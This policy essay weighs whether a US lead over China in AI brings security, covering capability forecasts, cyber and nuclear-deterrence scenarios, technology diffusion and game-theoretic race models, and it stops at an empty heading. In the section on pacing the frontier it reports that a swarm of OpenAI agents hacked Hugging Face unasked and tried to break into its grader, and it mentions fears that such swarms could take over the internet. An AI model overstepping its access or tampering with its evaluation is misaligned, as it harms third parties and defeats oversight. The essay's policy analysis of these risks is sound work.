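The AI Futures Project is the forecasting group behind "AI 2027", a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research and rapidly improves itself during 2027. Five days after METR's report, the group brought its forecasts forward. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines its milestone, a *superhuman AI researcher*, as AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. All the forecasters now think it will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down a great deal. Daniel Kokotajlo, previously the most bullish of them, had given a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029. Eli Lifland's median forecast moved from about 2030 to 2027. The forecasters also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028.

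These forecasters want a pause in frontier development followed by an international agreement. They accept the premise about rising capability more fully than almost anyone, yet they don't conclude that the United States should simply go faster.

The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. One reason for caution is that when growth feeds on itself, small differences in how fast it accelerates can move an event by a long way. A simple model that the AI Futures Project published in August shows how. It starts with the present speed-up from AI in coding, where 2 means that work goes twice as fast. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the forecasters assume that the excess over 1 grows exponentially. The waiting time is then:

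time to milestone = doubling time × log₂[(required speed-up − 1) ÷ (present speed-up − 1)]

Kokotajlo's median estimate of the present speed-up was 2. He treated about 1.04, the low end of a METR study, as a rough lower bound, because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to join the study. A survey of Anthropic's staff in April gave an average of 4. The table shows what each starting point implies if the milestone needs a speed-up of 9, an illustrative figure.

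| Present speed-up | Wait if the excess doubles every 4 months | Wait if it doubles every 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | 31 months | 46 months |
| 2 | 12 months | 18 months |
| 4 | 6 months | 8 months |

Slowing the doubling time from four months to six lengthens the projected wait for any given capability by half. Differing estimates of how much AI helps programmers today have a larger effect, shifting the projected date by two years or more.

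The group's own forecasts have been unstable in the same way. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model had, largely because the forecasters had become less optimistic about how much AI would speed up research before then. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded the group's original scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and found that progress on the measurable predictions had run at about 65% of the expected pace, which they later revised to 75%. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median for the full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In November the forecasts moved earlier again, this time by years. The forecasters deserve credit for publishing their reversals, but a government should not build a plan that works only if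 their most recent date is right.

Assuming that the forecasts are hype would be equally risky. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of progress and found that most people had expected too little. Superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical questions, were among the furthest off. The leaders of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic. Progress they expected in six months tended to take six to 18 months. If Amodei's "year or two" is off by the same proportion, the actual time would be one to six years.

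A better sceptical argument than the charge of hype is that research gets harder as it goes on. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* summarises work by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who find that each further step in AI has taken more resources than the last and that new ideas are probably getting harder to find. Faster research might then do little more than offset the rising difficulty. On the other side, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel compares AI research with mathematics, where models could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023 and have since solved one of the Millennium Prize problems. Patel thinks AI research also rewards enormous persistence in trying fairly simple ideas, so progress there could be just as sudden.

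There is strong evidence that AI will become much more capable, but much weaker evidence that it will transform military power by 2028. Defence planners should take that date seriously as a possibility, though proponents of the security argument often treat it as certain.

### The Chinese state's conduct

Whether a Chinese lead would threaten other countries also depends on what the Chinese state would do with it. Anthropic's case begins with what the Chinese Communist Party already does. The party uses AI to censor speech and enforce harsh policies on ethnic minorities. In Xinjiang, security agencies combine facial recognition, biometric records and monitoring of communications to watch the population. State hackers break into foreign companies and government agencies. The armed forces buy commercial AI, including DeepSeek models that coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles.

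Anthropic and Aschenbrenner both worry that AI would make dictatorship much harder to end. Dictators have always needed people to carry out surveillance, arrests and killings, and those people can refuse. Machines that obey every order would remove this limit. Aschenbrenner also cites China's repression of Hong Kong and its threat to take Taiwan by force. He says nobody knows which values are right, so he wants to preserve societies that can argue, experiment and correct their mistakes. His objection to a dictatorship with superintelligence is therefore not simply that its values are worse.

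Much of this evidence concerns how the Party treats people under its own rule. That is a serious moral reason not to want it to lead in AI, but a threat to US national security requires harm to other states. The hacking and the pressure on Taiwan are better evidence of such a threat, though states with very different political systems, including the United States, also spy on foreign networks. Chhabra told the Senate subcommittee that the Party seeks "run-the-table dominance" in critical technologies and wants other countries to depend on Chinese products while China depends on nobody. He also quoted Xi's call in April 2025 to "face up to the gap" in basic theory and key technologies. Those words could equally come from a government that plans to dominate or from one that fears being at a rival's mercy.

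Critics of the premise reply that it assumes a state's type of government reveals its intentions. A dictatorship can be brutal at home and cautious abroad, and an elected government can start wars. Aschenbrenner writes that he does not know the Party's intentions and that it might behave responsibly even with superintelligence. Amodei does not think elections are enough protection. He warns that a democratic government could use autonomous drones or mass surveillance against its own citizens, and he wants American law to prevent it.

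Defenders of the argument can fall back on the weaker premise that nobody could stop China from abusing a decisive advantage if it chose to. They then do not have to show that it would. Defence ministries often plan this way, because a rival may still have its weapons after its leaders abandon their promises. This premise is much easier to accept, but it applies equally to any country that might gain such an advantage.

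The American texts are alarming when read from Beijing. Aschenbrenner argues that a country with superintelligence could probably find its adversary's nuclear submarines, sabotage its missiles with tiny drones and destroy its deterrent without heavy losses. He wants the United States to be that country and to use its lead to enforce safety rules on the rest of the world. Amodei wants a coalition of democracies that shares chips among its members and denies them to adversaries. Anthropic expects an "overwhelming" American advantage to deter aggression and give Washington leverage over Beijing. A Chinese official who plans for the worst, as American officials do, could fit those passages into the same four premises and conclude that China must not be behind. After Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, one Chinese cybersecurity analyst wrote that China was still sharpening swords while the other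 side had set up an automatic Gatling gun.

The symmetry doesn't mean the two countries are equally dangerous. Courts, elections and a free press make it more likely that someone will expose and stop an American abuse of AI, and the Party faces no comparable check. But those institutions mostly protect Americans and give a foreign government less assurance.

In practice the US government treats China's intentions as open to influence. Bessent said in May that the two countries would start talks on keeping powerful models away from terrorists and other non-state groups. Avcioglu reported in *US can hold AI talks with China* (2026) that Bessent thought this was possible only because the United States was ahead. ChinaTechNews reported in *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) that by November the two governments had set up a dialogue on testing models and reporting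 serious incidents, but had not committed to slowing down. Both governments fear harm from terrorists or accidents, which gives them something to bargain over even if each distrusts the other completely.

### Whether today's gap predicts a later one

The argument already applies to existing models, mainly in hacking. With access to Mythos Preview, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security flaws in one month than in all of 2025. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese developer had built such a model first, the Chinese Communist Party could have used it to get further into American infrastructure. The larger claims, about armies and nuclear deterrents, depend on the gap that will exist when much stronger systems arrive, so today's gap matters to them only if it helps to predict the later one.

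Today's gap may be a poor predictor of the future gap, because AI that speeds up AI research could either widen the gap or shrink it. Suppose the best Chinese model is eight points behind the best American one on a scale like METR's, and Chinese models improve by 15 points a year. If American models improve at the same rate, the gap stays at eight points, or about six months. If American models improve by 29 points a year, the gap after a year is 22 points, and Chinese developers will need nearly 18 months to reach the level American models have by then. That lead would be within Anthropic's target of 12 to 24 months without any new policy.

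If Chinese developers get the same speed-up at the same time, both countries improve by 29 points a year, the gap stays at eight points, and the lag falls to little more than three months. Chinese developers could get the speed-up in several ways. Anthropic says that Chinese companies already use American models as tools in their own AI research. Aschenbrenner feared that Chinese spies would steal a finished automated AI researcher, so that China would not need to build its own.

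Both of Anthropic's scenarios for 2028 start from the same gap in 2026, so measuring that gap more precisely would not show which one will happen. It would be more useful to know whether AI is speeding up research at DeepSeek, Moonshot or Z.ai as much as it seems to be at Anthropic, the only company METR's report covers.

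## How a lead in AI could become power over another state

A country could have the best AI models and still be unable to make a rival do anything. The second premise of the security argument is that AI capability can be turned into power, and the third is that the leader can use that power in time. The newsletter writer Bauschard (2026) complains in *The Race to What?* that people who warn of a Chinese lead rarely explain how a slightly better model would lead to military domination. Amodei, for example, has written that China could use AI-driven drones to dominate democracies if it were ahead. Bauschard replies that somebody would still have to design the aircraft, find the minerals, build the factories and train the units. He thinks a lead matters when it lets one side do something specific to the other, such as break into its weapons systems in a way it can't detect or recover from.

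### Decisive advantage and a useful edge

A decisive advantage lets one state impose its will on another despite resistance. A useful edge is a smaller advantage, such as better intelligence or cheaper drones. A state with an edge can win a battle or even a limited war, but the weaker state can still refuse a demand that threatens its survival.

Very large advantages have often not given one state decisive power over another. Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, discussed several cases with 80,000 Hours in late 2025. The US economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, and the American and South Korean economies together are about 1,000 times the size of North Korea's. Yet the United States has little power to make either government give way on anything it cares about deeply. Winter-Levy argues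 that the outcome of a dispute between nuclear states depends less on resources than on which side will run the greater risk of nuclear war. A state defending its territory or its regime will usually risk more than one that wants a concession.

Technological superiority was also not enough for the United States to win in Vietnam or Afghanistan, where its opponents had no nuclear weapons. In the late 1940s, when it was the only country with nuclear weapons, it did not use them to subdue the Soviet Union. The United States had few bombs for most of those years, which weakens the example, but it does show that leaders may decline to use an advantage. Lawfare similarly argues that the AI race has no finish line unless the winner is prepared to conquer a peaceful competitor.

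In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), Jim Mitre of RAND, an American research organisation, described two ways a lead in AI could matter. He drew on a paper he had written with his colleague Joel Predd. The first is a "wonder weapon", a sudden capability that would give a decisive advantage to whoever has it first. The second is a systemic shift, which would change the basic conditions of military competition, such as whether it is easier to hide forces or to find them. Mitre thinks history suggests that in such a shift, adopting a technology well matters more than inventing it. His other three problems are amateurs building dangerous weapons, AI systems acting on their own, and instability between rivals, all of which could arise whichever country leads.

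Hacking and attacks on nuclear forces are the likeliest wonder weapons. Cheaper weapons production and faster economic growth would be systemic shifts.

### Cyber operations

To break into a network, an attacker needs an unfixed flaw, a program that exploits it, and usually several more flaws to get from the first machine to anything valuable. Few people have the skill to do all of this. Mitre asks what would happen if a company announced a model that could do the work of a million programmers, each as good as the top 1% of human programmers. A state with such a model might carry out what he calls a "splendid first cyber strike", leaving the victim unable to hack back.

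Claude Mythos Preview is the best evidence that a lead in AI could become power over another state. Borah (2026) reports in *What Claude Mythos Reveals About the Future of Cybersecurity* that the model had found thousands of flaws across every major operating system and browser by the time Anthropic announced it. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. While Anthropic held the model back, a single company could find flaws in software that almost every government uses. Anthropic gave selected defenders access through Project Glasswing, but a government in the same position could have kept the flaws secret and used them against another state.

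State hackers already use AI, though with modest results so far. In November 2025 Anthropic said it had disrupted an espionage campaign that it attributed with high confidence to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. Defence Matters reports that the hackers targeted about 30 organisations and got into a small number. They used Anthropic's own model, Claude, by posing as legitimate security professionals. Because the model was American, the operation did not require a Chinese lead in AI.

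Noah Smith, the economist who writes Noahpinion, thinks AI hacking could upset the balance of power because it has no equivalent of mutually assured destruction. He imagines that China gains a big lead in AI, breaks into American banks and brokerages, and erases people's savings. The United States would probably not launch nuclear missiles in response, and it could not hack China back because China's better AI would also defend its networks.

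One reply is that defenders can use the same tools. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan point out in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* that software has for years been better than people at finding some kinds of flaw. Some of these tools feed a program many unusual inputs until it crashes, and others work out mathematically which inputs would reach a dangerous part of the code. Although anyone could download them, the tools ended up strengthening defence, partly because the people who run a system have deeper access to it than outsiders do. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the early internet was much rougher, and that 15-year-olds could take down leading shopping sites. They expect schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies to be in real danger this time.

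A fix also protects only those who install it. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, therefore wants to extend the American lead from about seven months to 18 or more, so that banks, hospitals and power companies can strengthen their networks before China has a model like Mythos. This is a good argument for a lead, but a defensive one. The lead only delays the danger, because a follower that stays the same distance behind still passes one dangerous threshold after another, as Chhabra told Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute.

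The United States and China run much of the same software. If the country ahead in AI kept a flaw secret so that it could attack the other, its own hospitals and banks would stay exposed to anyone else who found the flaw. It could tell the software's makers instead, but their fix would reach its rival too.

Smith's claim about retaliation is also too strong. The United States could answer an attack on its banks with sanctions, a blockade or conventional strikes, and a nuclear threat becomes easier to believe as an attack comes closer to destroying the country. Winter-Levy describes the record of using sanctions, information campaigns and hacking against nuclear-armed states as "extremely mixed, to put it very generously". A lead of a few months probably matters more in hacking than anywhere else. The leading state could use it to do enormous damage, but would find it much harder to force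 a nuclear power to submit.

### Nuclear deterrence

Nuclear deterrence depends on a *second strike*, the ability to hit back with devastating force after a nuclear attack. According to Lalwani, an attacker could take this ability away by destroying all the rival's nuclear weapons at once, cutting the communications its leaders use to order a launch, or shooting down any missiles that survive.

Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. They can stay submerged for months in tens of millions of square miles of ocean, and seawater blocks radar. Nuclear submarines are so quiet that they have occasionally collided with each other. AI might combine faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors that detect steel hulls, and satellites that detect wakes on the surface. But the sensors would have to cover a vast area, including waters the rival patrols, and the rival could jam them or play recordings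 of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers. Winter-Levy cites work by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least another 20 years.

Mobile launchers, the missile-carrying trucks that Russia and China use, are more vulnerable to AI. The United States probably already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine. Pictures of the launchers on parade in Beijing could help train a model to recognise them in those images. In most unclassified studies, the attacker bombards the whole area where a launcher might be, so narrowing that area would also save warheads. But the launchers' owner has cheap countermeasures. It can hang netting over roads, build decoys or drive the trucks faster, and none of these requires AI as good as the attacker's.

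The attacker also has to be almost perfect. Suppose a country has 100 submarines and launchers, and an attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one. If the chances are independent, then:

chance of destroying all 100 = 0.99^100 ≈ 37%

Even with a 99.9% chance of destroying each target, there is about a one in ten chance that at least one survives, and a single submarine can carry up to 200 warheads. In practice the chances would not be independent, because a detection method that works on one submarine would probably work on most of them. This makes complete success more likely than the formula implies. But if the rival has found a way to fool the method, much of its force could survive, and the attacker could not run a full test beforehand.

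The other two approaches have similar problems. American officials have discussed spending about $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a missile shield that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. Some command bunkers are 700 metres underground, too deep for a direct nuclear hit to destroy. British submarines carry sealed letters from the prime minister that may order retaliation if the country has been destroyed, and the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to trigger a launch if its leaders were dead. A cyberattack on the command network is the hardest threat to assess, because the network's flaws are secret and any rehearsal on the real network could look like the start of a war.

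Specialists disagree about how much a state would gain from an attack that destroyed only part of a rival's nuclear arsenal. Many academics think destroying 90% of a large arsenal is of little use, since the remaining 10% could still devastate the attacker. American policymakers have long treated the difference between losing two cities and losing 20 as very important. On that view, AI could give a state bargaining power well before the state could fully disarm a rival, if the rival believed the state was willing to accept the damage from the surviving weapons.

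AI may also help the side that is hiding its forces. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* contrasts the fear of a disarming strike with the view of Edward Geist, a RAND researcher, who expects AI to improve deception and act as a "fog of war machine". In that case, deterrence would hold because neither side could trust what it saw.

Whether a lead in AI becomes power over a rival depends heavily on whether the rival notices the threat in time. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was better at tracking Soviet submarines than most people realised, partly because the Soviet Union was slow to make them quieter. A sudden improvement in how the United States analyses data it already collects could be just as hard for China or Russia to detect. But millions of new ocean sensors or a new missile shield would take years to install,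 where rivals could see them.

### Weapons research and production

*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) makes the best case that those obstacles could be overcome. Pimpale, an AI policy researcher, argues that disarming a nuclear power has been impossible mainly because it costs too much. If AI did most of the engineering, a leading country could build several enormous systems at once: radar and laser satellites to search the oceans for submarines, underwater drones to follow them, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. He thinks this could be feasible by the mid-2030s.

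His argument depends on the *cost-exchange ratio*, which is how much one side must spend to counter each dollar the other side spends. Suppose a nuclear missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million. The country with the missiles can then bankrupt the defender by building more of them. If AI cuts the price of the interceptor to $100,000 while the missile still costs $1 million, the defender gains the advantage.

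That example depends on costs falling a hundredfold, but Pimpale forecasts a fall of about tenfold. The interceptor would then cost $1 million, the same as the missile, so the country with the missiles could still keep up by matching its opponent's spending.

Even a tenfold fall in costs would be difficult. Pimpale examines the accounts of two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development takes 28–48% of their spending, and administration and sales take 21–22%. If AI did all of this work for free, total costs would fall by a factor of only two or three, because the other 31–51% would remain. For a tenfold fall, the companies would also have to cut the cost of making and launching their rockets by roughly 70–80%. Pimpale's answer is that many components are expensive because of the engineering and testing behind them. A device that measures which way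 a satellite is pointing can cost over $100,000, though its parts may cost only a few thousand. Military products require even more paperwork. Large savings are therefore plausible, but only if costs also fall far down the supply chain.

The rival's costs must also stay high while the leader's fall. It is reasonable to expect this if the rival is many years behind, but a rival six months behind would soon be designing cheaper missiles with similar AI.

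AI could affect ordinary weapons much sooner. Ukraine already uses it in autonomous drones. Chhabra hopes that frontier models can help the United States make up its deficit in defence manufacturing and perhaps overtake China. If he is right, AI can improve production, but a country can lead in AI and still trail in manufacturing, as the United States does now. Putting a model into a weapon can also be difficult. The Cipher Brief reports that the Pentagon can use OpenAI's models only through the cloud, so it can't build them into equipment that has to work after an enemy has cut communications.

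### Economic growth

A state with a more productive economy can pay for larger forces and tends to use them better. *Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) cites research on hundreds of battles and wars from 1898 to 1987 that linked economic productivity to military effectiveness. The political scientist Ding also told a Senate committee that economic growth has decided which states dominate over the long run (*National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*, 2023).

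The main obstacle to turning a lead in AI into power over another state is time. If AI raised one country's growth by two percentage points a year and did nothing for its rival, the first economy would gain about 22% on the second in ten years and need 35 years to double in relative size. To double its relative size in five years, it would have to grow about 15 points faster a year, which no large economy has done for long.

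A short delay matters much less than a permanent difference. If the rival gets the same two-point boost six months later, it falls about 1% behind and stays there. With a 15-point boost it would fall about 7% behind, which is a real loss but hardly enough to put one great power under another's control. A lag of some months in AI models could change the balance through growth only if it led to a lasting difference in how well the two countries use AI. Knowledge also crosses borders easily. By one estimate Ding cites, 93% of productivity growth in high-income countries comes from knowledge that originated abroad.

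### How slowly armies and economies adopt technology

The main objection to the second and third premises is based on *diffusion*, the spread of a technology into everyday use. Ding argues that diffusion matters more than invention for a *general-purpose technology*, one that, like steam power or electricity, keeps improving, has uses almost everywhere and needs other things to change around it. In *Jeffrey Ding on the Diffusion of AI Technology*, an interview with Wang (2025), he said that the leading countries in past industrial revolutions were those that spread such technologies across their whole economies, and not necessarily those that monopolised the newest inventions.

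Electricity is his best example. Industrial dynamos arrived in the 1870s, but the full effect on manufacturing productivity came only in the 1920s. Factory owners gained little by replacing one big steam engine with one big electric motor. The large gains came after they reorganised their factories so that each machine had its own motor.

Armed forces were slow too. The US Navy could have used radio from 1899 but took about 15 years to integrate it fully, as Ding and Dafoe describe. Senior officers' dislike of radio was a bigger problem than the equipment. Captains had made their own decisions at sea, and radio let people on shore give them orders.

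A country can be early with an invention and still fail to benefit, as Russia did. Its forces pioneered radio jamming in combat in 1904. Ten years later, at the Battle of Tannenberg, one of the two main Russian armies had only 25 telephones. The Germans listened to Russian marching orders because the Russians lacked the equipment and training to encrypt them, and the Germans took about 100,000 Russians prisoner. Russia had few electrical engineers and no leading electrical companies. Yet its submarines were much closer to Britain's in quality, so general backwardness does not fully explain the failure. Ding and Dafoe conclude that armed forces need a strong civilian industry behind them to make full use of a general-purpose technology, though they warn that one case can't prove a general rule.

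If AI takes as long as electricity did, counting from the breakthroughs of the early 2010s, its largest military effects might not arrive until around the 2050s. A slow spread would not necessarily help the country that is behind. Ding and Dafoe expect the country with the stronger industrial base to pull ahead over decades, and they reject the common view that civilian technologies spread quickly and even out military power.

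It is unclear which country that would be. Using rankings from 2020, Ding found China close to the United States in innovation (an average rank of 13.8 against 11.9) but well behind in diffusion (47.2 against 26.9), a gap he called China's "diffusion deficit". The evidence is old, and some of it measures cloud services and general internet use instead of AI. In the same testimony, Ding put Chinese language models years behind American ones, which has not held up. If Chan is right that Chinese policymakers now put spreading AI ahead of building human-level AI, the deficit may also have shrunk. According to AI Index figures in The Cipher Brief, the United States ranks only 24th in the world for AI adoption, with 28% of people using it.

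Ding also told the senators that his argument applied mainly to economic growth and less to military power. Narayanan and Kapoor make a broader claim. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they divide the path from a new capability to its effects into four stages: developers build a model, they turn it into products, people learn to use the products, and organisations and laws change. Each stage has its own speed limit, and the last is the least predictable. Air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, though the harm from not modernising it is obvious. Narayanan and Kapoor expect gradual effects even if models keep improving quickly, so a laboratory breakthrough would not refute their view.

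The Pentagon's experience so far fits this account. Aaron Estes, a former defence and intelligence official, told The Cipher Brief that most military AI programmes get stuck between the prototype and trusted use. They need clean data, secure computers, clear lines of authority and connections to old systems. A political dispute with the company that built the best model can cause further delays, and while it lasts the armed forces get little use from their country's lead in AI. Anthropic was the first company to put frontier models on the US government's classified networks, but it refused to lift its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The Pentagon then designated it a supply-chain risk, and the company sued.

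### Whether AI agents could speed up adoption

AI agents might be able to help reorganise the workplaces that adopt them, which electric motors could not do for factories. They could write the software that connects a model to old systems, clean the data, run simulated trials and train the staff. An agent that works through the same screens and documents as a human employee may require little reorganisation. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects both the claim that advanced AI will spread slowly and the claim that its progress is subject to strict speed limits.

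Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that the most important limits lie outside the technology, so better AI doesn't remove them. The disagreement is about why adoption is slow. If the cause is a shortage of skilled workers, AI agents can do the work. If organisations are waiting for a law, a budget, a security clearance or a live exercise, agents can prepare the paperwork faster but can't give the approval. Both kinds of delay are common. CSIS's *It's Time for AI Policy to Get Serious* finds that outside software, companies often need customised combinations of programs, machines and organisational changes before AI is much use.

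The diffusion objection applies least to attackers. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves write that attackers can cause harm without going through slow organisational adoption. A small team of state hackers can use a new model within days, while the hospital it attacks has to test and install every fix. Slow diffusion can therefore make an AI lead more dangerous when it is used for hacking, because it holds back defenders more than attackers.

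### When a model lead decides the outcome

A simple example shows how a lead in models and the speed of adoption interact. Country A has a new model six months before country B. A's armed forces need 18 months to field it, meaning to put it into regular use, and B's need 10. A fields the model in month 18. B gets its own equivalent in month 6 and fields it in month 16, two months before A. In general:

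A fields first if its lead in models > A's fielding time − B's fielding time

Here A's forces are eight months slower, so a six-month lead is not enough. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Case | A fields in month | B fields in month | Who is first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 18 | 16 | B, by 2 months |
| A's lead is 12 months | 18 | 22 | A, by 4 months |
| A needs only 12 months to field | 12 | 16 | A, by 4 months |
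| Both take twice as long to field | 36 | 26 | B, by 10 months |
| Both take a third as long to field | 6 | about 9 | A, by about 3 months |
| Hacking: both need 1 month | 1 | 7 | A, by 6 months |

A gains as much by cutting its fielding time by six months as by doubling its lead. B's advantage comes from faster adoption, so it shrinks when adoption becomes quick in both countries. If agents shorten fielding times in both, the better model is more likely to decide the outcome. But a lead of six months hardly matters if Ding is right that adoption takes many years.

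The example assumes that A fields one model and then stops, but in reality both countries would keep replacing their models. Once the data links and procedures exist, an upgrade might take two months in either country, and A's forces would then be using models six months ahead of B's. But if every upgrade in A needed a new ten-month security review, while B's still took two months, B would again be ahead by two months. An army that can replace its models quickly may therefore gain more in the long run than one that fields its first model early.

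A lead in AI is useful only if it lasts long enough to use. Winter-Levy compares how fast AI progress turns into an advantage with how fast a threatened state adapts. A four-month lead would be plenty of time to steal data from unpatched networks, and perhaps to fight a campaign with better drones if factories had already built them. It would not be enough time to put tens of thousands of interceptors into orbit, and the rival would see the launches and could start building more missiles.

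## Whether a larger lead makes the situation safer or more dangerous

A country that is well ahead in AI can slow down to test its models properly and still stay ahead. But the country behind may decide that it will soon be at its rival's mercy and do something reckless to prevent that. People who stress the leader's freedom to be careful usually want a bigger American lead, while those more worried about how the follower would react think a bigger lead could bring on a conflict.

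### How much caution a lead can buy

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, treats the American lead as time that democracies can use to work on safety. The essay, published on 12 September, gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI now does so much of the work of building new AI that progress has accelerated sharply since about the summer. The second is that a swarm of OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face without being asked, and tried to break into the program that was grading them. Amodei worries that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet.

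He wants independent evaluators to work inside each AI company, companies in democratic countries to agree on limits to the pace of progress, and the United States to seek some coordination with China. He does not want to halt training, but he thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities would greatly reduce the danger if researchers used the time well.

The lead over China limits how much time democracies can gain by slowing down on their own. Amodei writes that if they slow down by more than their lead, projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party will pull ahead. Suppose the United States is seven months ahead and halves its pace while China carries on as before. China catches up after 14 months, during which American developers make seven months of normal progress. If the United States slows to a quarter of its pace instead, China catches up after about nine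 months, and American developers make a little over two months of progress. The total delay to American progress is seven months in both cases, although the gentler slowdown lasts longer.

Seven months is well short of a year or two, so Amodei wants to keep the lead as large as possible through chip controls and action against smuggling, remote access and distillation. An opinion article in The New Indian Express, *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, objects that this asks the United States to slow down and widen its lead at the same time. The United States can do both only if the controls slow China more than the agreement slows American companies.

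The calculation also assumes that Chinese progress doesn't depend on American progress. A newsletter essay, *America First*, suggests that coordinated restraint by American developers would probably slow open models elsewhere too, though its author calls this speculation. If it is right, the lead stretches further:

delay the leader can afford = lead ÷ (1 − share of the slowdown that spreads to the follower)

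If half of any American slowdown spreads to China, a seven-month lead pays for 14 months of delay.

Some precautions would use up only a small part of the lead. In November, Amodei proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one. Lifland estimates in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that this would delay the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher by about two months, and of AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Ordinary safety rules would use up even less of the lead. The blogger Scott Alexander estimates in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* that the testing and disclosure laws he examined would add 1–2% to the cost of training a model.

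Lifland thinks making superintelligence safe will require a slowdown of many years, far longer than the American lead would allow. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, try hard to negotiate a deal with China, and resume slowly only if China seemed determined to race anyway. Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable. They disagree mainly about how long the safety work will take. A larger lead could give the United States enough time for a year or two of safety work, but if the work takes a decade, a few more months would make little difference and only an agreement would help.

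### A model of two rival developers

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, worked out how competition affects safety when the first team to finish gains a great deal. They make these assumptions:

- Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ.
- Each team chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
- A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI.
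- The winner's AI succeeds with a probability equal to the winner's safety level. Otherwise it causes a disaster.
- A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the *enmity* between the teams. If e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose a leader with capability 1.5 faces a follower with 1.2, both know these numbers, and enmity is 1. If the leader takes every precaution, its score is 0.5. The follower can then win by cutting its safety level to 0.6, which gives it a score of 0.6. The leader has to cut its own safety level in response, and the two keep undercutting each other until the follower has no precautions left to drop. By then the leader's safety level is 0.3, so it wins but has a 70% chance of causing a disaster. In general:

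leader's safety level = lead ÷ enmity, up to a maximum of 1

Doubling the lead from 0.3 to 0.6 would reduce the chance of disaster from 70% to 40%. Halving the enmity would have the same effect, because the follower would get some benefit from the leader's success and stop cutting corners sooner.

Armstrong and colleagues also found that information can increase the danger. The table shows the chance of disaster under their formulas for two teams, averaged over all possible capabilities.

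| µ | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In the top row, a team that knows neither side's capability has an even chance of winning. Cutting its safety level by 0.01 would raise that chance by half a percentage point, but it would also add one percentage point to the risk of disaster in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway. These effects cancel out, so the team has no reason to cut. When both capabilities are public, a leader with a rival close behind has to drop some precautions to stay ahead. This happens in three-quarters of races.

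The follower in this model can compete only by cutting corners. It can't steal or sabotage the leader's work, or strike a deal. A larger lead therefore always makes the outcome safer in the model, which can't show whether a large lead would provoke an attack.

The leader's closest rival may be in its own country. The newsletter writer Alberto observes that two American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, dominate the frontier. If they are only weeks apart, a seven-month lead over China gives neither much room for caution. Competition law makes it hard for them to agree to slow down, which is one reason Amodei wants the government's help.

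### What this implies for publishing counts of computing power

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, modelled states that must choose between safety and speed when adopting a dangerous military technology. In their model, learning about a rival's capability can raise or lower the risk, because states compete less when they find they are far apart, but compete harder and take more risks when they find they are close. The danger is usually greater when a small lead greatly improves the chance of victory.

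The effect of publishing a count of chips therefore depends partly on the result. Evidence that the United States has many times China's computing power might calm American developers, while evidence of a near-tie could make both sides hurry. Keeping the counts secret would not make the situation as safe as the model's first column, which assumes ignorance, because companies know what they own and governments have satellites and spies. Without public counts, officials would rely on private estimates, and fear or lobbying could make those estimates show a closer race than there is. A careful public count would reduce the risk by correcting that bias, but one that exaggerated China's progress would increase it.

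Counts of data centres and computing power could also help two governments check that both were keeping to an agreement. RAND concludes from its model of the race that incentives will favour speed until the countries can coordinate based on common knowledge of the risks, meaning that each understands the danger and knows that the other does too. Learning that a rival is close behind encourages a country to hurry, though it might show restraint if it knew the rival was also afraid of an accident.

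### Why a lead may frighten the follower

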